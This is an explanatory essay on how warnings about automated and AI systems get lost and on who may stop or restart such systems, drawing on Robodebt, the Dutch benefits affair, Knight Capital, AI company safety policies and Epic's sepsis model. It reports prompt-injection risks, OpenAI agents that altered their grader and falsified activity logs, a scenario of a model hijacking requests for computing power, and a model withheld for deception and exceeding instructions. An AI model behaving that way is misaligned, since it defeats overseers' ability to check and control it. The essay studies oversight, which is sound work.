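In a study by Cuellar, 105 students each played a project leader who had just been warned of serious problems and had to choose between launching the system and holding it back for more tests. They were more willing to hold it back when they thought the warning was relevant, and its perceived relevance depended largely on whether the person giving it seemed credible and had the job of reporting on projects. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) describes a similar result, in which people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or had no formal reporting role.

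When frontline workers see an AI system harming people, their warning may be the earliest and the best informed about the harm, but also the easiest to dismiss. Caseworkers, for example, are employed to process cases, and few of them can explain how the software works.

*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments in which decision-makers took a warning more seriously when they saw the messenger as a partner rather than an opponent. The difference shrank when the researchers described the outcomes as losses instead of gains.

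A manager has some reason to discount a weak source, because real warnings are often mistaken, whereas in the experiments the researchers had decided that the project was in trouble. But even a fairly unreliable source can justify a stop. Suppose a manager puts the probability of a fault at 2%, and staff are three times as likely to raise a particular complaint when the system is faulty as when it is sound. The complaint raises the probability to about 6% (0.06 / 1.04), which is above the 4% at which the benefits agency in the earlier example should suspend its software.

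Warnings can also fail at the top of an organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes the launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, in October 2013. Outside consultants had warned in late March of many of the problems that later crippled the site, and some senior White House officials heard about the findings in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. After the launch, a White House spokesman said nobody had anticipated the size and scope of the problems.

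### When nothing has gone wrong so far

Sometimes people stop seeing a problem as a problem, so there is no warning for anyone to hide or ignore. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her work on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The crew came home safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually accepted damage that the design had never allowed for.

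The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI products in an essay that Willison discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger worries about systems that take consequential actions based on a language model's output, even though the model doesn't follow instructions reliably. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies relax their guard or drop human checks. Rehberger argues by analogy and does not measure how often companies do this, but anyone can look for the pattern in an organisation by comparing its current checks with those it promised at launch.

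A period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose a system has a 10% probability of a serious fault, and the fault, if present, has a 1% chance each week of causing a visible accident. Even a faulty system would then have about a 74% chance of getting through 30 weeks without a visible accident, so 30 such weeks lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 7.6%.

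### Robodebt: five years from legal advice to a halt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple automation and did not learn from data. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A computer compared tax records with the income people had declared. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the computer spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits.

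Staff had reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. After its full launch in September 2016, the online system was sending out 20,000 notices a week. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so averaging earnings was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, pieced together what happened to the warnings. The table follows some of them. It draws on the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and on The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* and LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. "Social Services" is the department responsible for benefits policy.

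| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the law | No evidence that Human Services received the advice at the time |
| January 2015 | A Social Services official drafted an email stating that neither policy nor law supported the plan | Later edits toned down the wording |
| February 2015 | Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation | By 3 March the draft cabinet proposal stated that it needed none |
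| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about averaging with her supervisor and an internal help desk | The full launch went ahead in September |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis in a case before the court | Human Services recalculated that person's debt to nil and sought a further opinion |
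| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed the problem | The government stopped raising debts on averages alone on 19 November |

The warning of February 2015 disappeared within two weeks. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a document that mentioned the need for legislation. The proposal that followed did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials into thinking that the scheme would not use averaging. It accepted that Morrison had relied on his officials' assurances. He was dealing with 51 proposals from his own portfolio, and the paperwork for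 this one indicated that it needed no legislation.

People can also withhold a warning simply because they assume the matter is closed. Paul Menzies-McVey, a former chief counsel at Social Services, told the inquiry that he had known of three pieces of legal advice against the scheme, as JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023) reports. He had not passed them on because he believed they were "no longer of significance".

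By January 2017 newspapers were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Human Services paused the online system and worked on the problems people had using it, but kept the averaging. Meanwhile the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into the scheme. Social Services gave him a new in-house legal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

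One of those officials was Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary who had emailed her own concerns about averaging in January 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had intentionally misled the ombudsman. In April 2017 the ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and the scheme resumed. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report against anyone who questioned the scheme.

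A tribunal that hears benefit appeals also set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services complied with each ruling but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few outsiders could see the pattern. Because the department treated each ruling as a correction to a single case, it could lose repeatedly without reconsidering the scheme.

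The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body. In March 2026 that body reported that Withnell and Wilson, who had already retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt and key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

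The anti-corruption body also blamed a rushed timetable, a compliance branch that knew little about social security law, and a senior official's unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver. These conditions would have discouraged honest people from objecting too.

### The Dutch memo of 2017

A warning can fail even when giving it is part of the messenger's job, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority's benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. It had stopped their childcare benefit during a fraud investigation into a childminding agency. The students in the experiments listened to credible specialists like Palmen, but her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry condemned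 the treatment of parents in the wider affair, which harmed tens of thousands of them, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The benefits office came closer to using AI than Robodebt's managers did, because it had a self-learning model that scored applications for risk and selected which ones staff should check. However, a human fraud team carried out the investigation that Palmen criticised. Her memo is therefore evidence of how an organisation treats a legal warning, but it is little evidence of how the organisation would respond to doubts about the model.

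### What employees leave out when outsiders ask

Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of this from other industries. The paper examines reviews in which an independent firm checks whether an AI company is following its own published safety rules.

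The same employees also have reasons to hold back. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that nothing will change. Many are well paid, and if a launch would raise the company's value, everyone involved may gain from a report that finds no problems. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared the reward.

Legal concerns can also keep staff silent. Employees who have signed a confidentiality agreement may not know whether it allows them to answer honestly. If a review records that staff knew of a possible harm and did nothing, someone who later sues the company could use the record as evidence of negligence. Lawyers who advise staff to say little may reduce that risk but make the review useless.

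Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for people who report problems, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover. Anonymity is hard in a small team, where a detailed description of a fault may identify the only person who could have seen it. A reviewer can rely less on brave individuals by first asking for documents, such as test results and complaint logs, and then asking several people about the same entry. Employees take less risk when they confirm a written record than when they are the first to mention a problem.

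### Checks that expose a lost warning

An auditor can start by measuring the time from the first complaint about a system to a decision on it, whatever the decision was. For Robodebt, this took five years, counting from the lawyers' advice of November 2014. The measurement should start with the frontline worker's first email or note, since a formal file may not exist until months later. The auditor also needs the age of every open complaint, because an average over settled complaints leaves these out and so looks too good.

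Every objection should also get a written answer, with a name and a date. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a version of this for legal advice, requiring the department, within three months of receiving a draft, either to have it finalised or to record why not. Under such a rule, the department would have had to do one or the other with the August 2018 draft by that November, a year before the government stopped averaging incomes.

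Officials can write false answers, as they did to the ombudsman, so the answer should come with the evidence behind it. The person who objected should see both, because they are likely to notice if the answer avoids the point. The commission similarly recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to cabinet with the proposal. By February 2026 the government had implemented that recommendation and most of those on legal practice, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

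Frontline staff need a direct route to the person who can suspend the system. The royal commission called for better ways for staff to give feedback and for senior executives to spend time in frontline jobs. The experiments on the deaf effect suggest going further by making it part of a caseworker's job to report suspected harm, so that a manager cannot treat the report as interference. To keep the volume manageable, organisations could limit the route to reports of harm to people and to objections left unanswered past a deadline.

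An auditor can test whether warnings reach the decision-maker by taking ten objections from frontline emails and asking the decision-maker which of them they heard about, when and from whom. For each objection that never arrived, the auditor can work upwards from the sender, asking each person what they passed on, until they find where it stopped.

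## Deciding in advance who may stop a system and on what evidence

A warning that reaches the top of an organisation achieves nothing if nobody there has the authority to act on it. The organisation has to decide in advance who may suspend a system, what evidence requires a decision, which steps short of a full stop are available and who may restart the system. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) cites a survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% of whom named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The survey came from Duffus and May's employer, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks and so has an interest in such results.

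### Who holds the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the system while this can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. They need information, authority, independence and time, but most candidates for the role lack at least one. For example, an ethics officer who may only recommend a stop lacks authority, while a board that has the authority but meets only four times a year lacks time.

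| Who holds stop authority | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Knows the system and can act within minutes | Loses the most from a stop |
| Independent risk officer | Has no sales target and can act alone | May know less about the system, and needs protection from dismissal |
| Committee | Combines several kinds of knowledge | Takes time to convene, and no one person answers for the result |
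| Board | Can overrule the executives | Meets rarely and depends on what managers tell it |
| Any trained user | Often sees the harm first | Sees only part of the picture and may fear retaliation |

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, an executive who runs AI and data governance at the software company Adobe argues for taking the power to stop an AI system away from the product team. The executive says ethics officers and governance councils can usually flag a problem but not stop the system, and that this decision generally belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Adobe therefore gave every AI system a named owner and set up a steering committee that reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team.

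The argument rests on one insider's experience and does not compare firms that separated the two roles with firms that did not. It does fit the incentives of the benefits manager in the earlier example, who bore all the downsides of stopping. But the article describes the Adobe committee's power as "escalation authority", which may be weaker than the stopping power it recommends for other organisations.

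A separate reporting line also gives little independence if the chief executive can dismiss the person who receives the reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

Some organisations give almost everyone the power to stop work or withdraw a product. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to halt the work. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how Amazon lets customer-support agents pull a product from sale when buyers report defects. Sharing the power makes it more likely that someone will use it when they should. If five people decide independently, and each would stop a system in 60% of the cases where stopping is right and 2% of those where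 it is wrong, at least one of them would stop it in about 99% of the right cases and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Rule | Stops when it should | Stops when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can stop it | 99% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 68% | Less than 0.01% |

The 99% figure assumes that the five decide independently. In practice, each may leave it to the others, as the people who walked past the escalator's stop button in Boston may have done.

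An organisation can have most of both advantages by letting any trained user stop the system for a few hours and having an independent officer decide whether the stop continues. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for outside supervisors of AI companies, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of who overrode a stop and why. They would also record decisions not to act. The Swiss financial regulator used many of its broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

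The same paper concedes that putting one person's name on the decision has a drawback. Someone who expects to take the blame for any bad outcome will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes judging the decision by what the person knew and whether they answered the objections in writing. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because reviewers who know how a case ended find it hard to ignore the outcome.

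Rosenbacke and colleagues would check whether stop authority exists outside the policy document by asking for a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a figure that outsiders can verify, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An organisation that has never stopped anything should admit it. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either good supervision or a badly built system. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative.

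### What should force a decision

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires either a suspension or a formal decision about one. With a trigger in place, the person in charge does not have to argue during a crisis that things are bad enough. The hard part is choosing the level. Suppose complaints arrive independently, averaging two a week for a system that works properly and six for a faulty one.

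| Trigger: complaints in one week | Chance that a sound system sets it off | Chance that a faulty system sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14%, or once in 7 weeks | 85% |
| 6 or more | 1.7%, or once in 60 weeks | 55% |
| 8 or more | 0.1%, or once in 17 years | 26% |

No single threshold does well in both columns, so it makes sense to set several. Four complaints could require a review within two days, and six could require a suspension. O'Brien and colleagues recommend the same approach, with low thresholds for mild responses and high ones for a shutdown, partly because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore alarms.

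Complaints also arrive late, and only from people who realise that something has gone wrong. Near misses can give an earlier signal, for example when a nurse catches a dangerous score before it affects the patient. They are more common than disasters, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But staff have to report them, and a manager who dislikes the numbers can discourage reporting.

Losing the ability to monitor the system should also be a trigger for stopping it. If the logs stop or the person who reads them leaves, nobody can tell whether the other triggers have been met. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified records of their own activity. A log that an agent can edit therefore doesn't count as monitoring, and a separate system has to keep the record.

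OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. If a rule had required work to halt after any unauthorised internet access, stopping would have depended less on their understanding of the traffic. OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. Under arrangements it published on 18 November 2026, models train without an internet connection, and work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

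Fixed triggers move judgement into defining and measuring the condition, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, rather than removing it. A product team that counts complaints about its own system can reclassify some as questions, so someone outside the team should keep the count. People also need the right to stop a system when no trigger has gone off, because the worst failures may be ones nobody listed.

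### Who has to prove what

In most organisations, a system runs until somebody proves that it is doing harm. Under the opposite rule, it stays off until somebody shows that it is safe enough. The two rules give the same result when the evidence is clear, but it usually is not in the first days after a warning. If staff think there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, they have neither proved harm nor shown that the system is safe enough, so it stays on under the first rule and goes off under the second.

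Who has to prove their case also affects how quickly the evidence appears. The product team and the developer usually have the logs, the test results and the people who understand them, while a claimant with an unexplained cut in payments has none of these. The team and the developer therefore benefit from delay if the system runs until someone proves harm. Keeping it off until they show that it is safe gives them a reason to investigate quickly and to keep good records from the start.

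Some AI companies apply the second rule to their most dangerous models, at least in their written policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training and states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

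Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a low-effort version of the rule for AI agents. Every agent gets a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it, so a forgotten agent doesn't keep running indefinitely.

The drawback is that nobody can prove a system will never do harm. Without a stated standard, the person in charge can reject any evidence and keep a useful system off indefinitely, or accept a long file that proves little. Applying the rule to low-risk systems such as spelling checkers would also waste a lot of time. A sensible compromise is to let ordinary systems run until a trigger goes off, after which those who want the system on have to justify running it. Where the possible harm is severe and irreversible, they should have to do so before launch.

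### Responses short of a shutdown

People are more willing to act early if they can choose something milder than a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, sorted the possible responses into five categories. These are meant for developers of advanced models that customers access over the internet.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block one account, or serve only approved customers |
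| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop customers retraining the model |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off access to the web |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power or destroy it |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, criminals use a model to run teams of agents, and the developer brings back an hourly limit for everyone except emergency services and similar customers. All five measures depend on the developer controlling access, so none can be enforced once anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

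Another scenario shows why a mild response can fail when nobody knows the cause. A model's customers begin to get answers unrelated to their questions. Once they mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but essential customers, but those customers still get strange answers. The written plan allows the head of the monitoring team to order a full shutdown without asking anyone, so the order given at five in the morning doesn't have to wait for the chief executive to wake up. The model turns out to have been hijacking other users' requests to obtain more computing power.

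O'Brien and colleagues also expected developers to resist using such responses. Cutting off a model can break customers' products, drive customers to less cautious competitors and expose the developer to claims for breach of contract. The developer may also doubt that stopping will help for long if freely downloadable models will soon match its own. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest writing contracts that allow restrictions, offering customers refunds or credits, and making shared industry commitments.

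Companies have since adopted parts of this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Ten scored at least 50% for having a protocol to decide whether development or deployment goes ahead. Plans for emergencies were less consistent. Nvidia committed to regular safety drills, while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. The scores cover written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

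The technical means of stopping AI systems have advanced further, though two examples from OpenAI do not settle who gives the order. The company's November 2026 arrangements include a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

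### Who may restart the system, and on what showing

Restarting should be harder than stopping. A needless stop wastes some time, but a premature restart exposes people to a harm that the organisation already knows about, and it leads staff to conclude that stopping was pointless. O'Brien and colleagues call for a separate process to authorise a restart, with extensive testing, preferably by outsiders, and an extremely high bar for any model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

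One proposed model is the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, the investigator reported it to the company, which informed the US drug regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. Before a trial could resume, the board investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from five countries to continue one of its trials. The procedure was cumbersome, and delaying a vaccine also leads to deaths, so an organisation running a less dangerous system will want a simpler procedure.

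An organisation should write down the restart conditions before anyone has a repaired system to defend. Otherwise the standard tends to drift towards whatever the repaired system can achieve. Medical researchers register what will count as success before a trial begins for the same reason. The conditions should at least require that someone has explained the cause, tested the repair on the cases that went wrong and confirmed that the monitoring works. Those who gain from the system should present the evidence, and someone else should judge it. A suspension also needs a date by which the organisation must decide whether to restart the system, give it up or extend the suspension, because people waiting for the service need an answer.

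### A worked example: a hospital triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort emergency patients by urgency. All the numbers in this example are invented. The tool scores 2,100 patients a week, and nurses can override any score. The worst error is a low-urgency score for someone who needs intensive care within 24 hours. When the tool is working properly, this happens about once every five weeks. The hospital has set three triggers.

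| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| One such error | Review by the next morning | Clinical safety officer |
| Two in one calendar week | Suspension | Senior nurse on duty |
| No monitoring data for two hours | Suspension | Senior nurse on duty |

A tool that is working properly would make two or more errors in 1.8% of weeks, or about once a year, a false-alarm rate the hospital considers tolerable. If a fault made the error ten times as common, the tool would make two or more in 59% of weeks.

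The supplier installs an update on a Tuesday. At 22:40 on Thursday, a patient goes to intensive care after the tool gave them a low score, the second such case that week. The senior nurse suspends the tool without calling anyone, and staff go back to the manual scale that they practise every month. Nobody yet knows which patients are at risk, so the nurse suspends the tool for all of them, even though limiting it to certain patients would be less disruptive. The clinical safety officer has 24 hours to confirm or lift the suspension, and the tool stays off if the officer does neither.

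On Friday the officer extends the suspension. The supplier finds that the update treats a missing oxygen reading as normal. Switching off the tool doesn't help patients it has already sent to the back of the queue, so staff look up every patient since Tuesday with a low score and a missing reading.

The supplier repairs the fault and asks for a restart. Watching the repaired tool for a week would prove little, because even the faulty version, which averages two errors a week, would make none in 14% of weeks. The hospital therefore runs the repaired version on 15 weeks of stored records, covering 31,500 patients with known outcomes. A sound tool should make about three errors on these records, and the faulty one about 30. The hospital has set a limit of eight errors, which a sound tool would meet more than 99% of the time and the faulty one almost never.

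The repaired tool makes four errors. It then runs on live readings for a week while the nurses work without seeing its scores. This checks whether the readings arrive correctly, which old records cannot show. The safety officer and an emergency doctor approve the restart in writing. The manager who bought the tool can give evidence but has no vote. For the first two weeks after the restart, nurses record their own assessment before they see the score, so that a remaining fault is less likely to influence them.

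### What share trading learned from Knight Capital

Share trading has dealt with fast automated failures for longer than most industries. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. On that server, a setting used by the new software activated an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

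At Knight, almost every arrangement described above was missing or disconnected. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any control that could stop orders. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, so they searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the fault worse.

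The SEC fined Knight $12 million under Rule 15c3-5, its market access rule adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance and to reject orders that exceed them. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule covers triggers and accountability but does not require a kill switch.

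Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Compliance staff must either have access to this control or be in constant contact with those who do. The regulation also requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, so monitoring draws on both the trader's knowledge and the risk function's independence.

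Other industries can copy these arrangements more easily than the numbers they rely on. A trading firm can measure its exposure in money from second to second, while a benefits agency may take months to learn whom it underpaid. Cancelling orders also does not reverse completed trades, so when Knight finally stopped, it still held unwanted positions worth billions of dollars.

### Who can halt a model at the AI companies

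The published policies of the leading AI developers differ on who may stop a system and on what evidence. The descriptions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies below come from the study by Stelling and colleagues, and both companies may have changed their policies since 2025.

| Company | Who decides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions | Unclear whether the officer is part of management's decision or an independent check on it |
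| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders approve or reject, and a board committee oversees | The leaders can overrule the advisers |
| Google DeepMind | The company has a protocol for launch decisions | No executive risk officer, and a score of 10% or less for escalation procedures |

Anthropic's policy is the only one of the three that gives a named post the power of approval. It also mentions withdrawing a released model, but only as a last resort. At OpenAI, the safety experts advise and the people responsible for the business decide, the arrangement the Adobe executive warns about. The board committee could correct a bad decision, provided it hears of the disagreement in time.

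OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such evaluators can inspect, warn and perhaps publish, but cannot stop anything. They propose supervisors who would be paid from a shared fund and whom the chief executive could not dismiss. These supervisors could block very large training runs, releases of models above a stated capability, and agents operating outside a closed test environment. No company has accepted such an arrangement,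 and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

OpenAI has nevertheless shown that it will hold back a finished model. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, so the decision had a commercial cost.

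It was still much easier than withdrawing a model in use. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers were already using GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the company's decision in August to pause its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. That pause was also much easier than withdrawing a model in use.

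O'Brien and colleagues noticed this difference in 2023. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. A model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be a much harder test of who can stop it.

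## Suppliers, contracts and a working fallback

In 2018, the US company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model draws its data from electronic patient records that Epic also supplies, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems use the company's software, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital that doubts the model is therefore questioning a company it relies on every day.

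### One hospital's pause, and the model's revision

The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were far too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital's committee for governing clinical AI made the decision. They attribute the excess alerts to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the patients it is now used for, because the pandemic had changed what a fever was likely to indicate.

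Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by comparing the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Even accurate alerts could have been a poor use of nurses' time, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The committee had good reason to pause the alerts without waiting for proof that the model was wrong.

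A Michigan team then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and generated alerts for 18% of all patients.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model first. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, which is about 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the study. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases. It would not have changed the 63%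 figure, which takes every possible threshold into account. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently from its model. This is a stronger point, because doctors disagree about the definition.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 with a new definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The second row of the table uses thresholds at which each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

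| Result across the four health systems | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without | 65–84% of the time | 82–92% of the time |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised version was better everywhere, though most of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. In August 2025, three years after the revised version's release, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Michigan had also resumed using the original for alerts at some point after its pause, and continued until it adopted the revised version in late 2024. Neither the critical study nor a better product was enough to make customers switch quickly.

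### Why the customer hesitates

A customer often can't tell how well a system is working. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they have little idea how often the model is wrong overall. The supplier knows more about the design and may hear complaints from many customers. Epic treated its model as a trade secret, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, and outside researchers could test it only once they had access to the records of a hospital that used it.

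Epic maintains that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, but they may not be free to tell anyone what they find. *Health record company pays hospitals* (2021), which summarises an investigation by STAT, reports that hospital researchers cannot disclose proprietary information and may worry that negative results will complicate their employer's relationship with Epic. If confidentiality terms stop one hospital from warning the others, each has to find the same fault itself.

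The customer may also have received money for adopting the system. STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for using its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The programme is still running, and Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* mentions a $755,000 grant to one Louisiana health system. These grants reward a broad range of practices and features, and they are not evidence that any hospital kept a poor model for the money.

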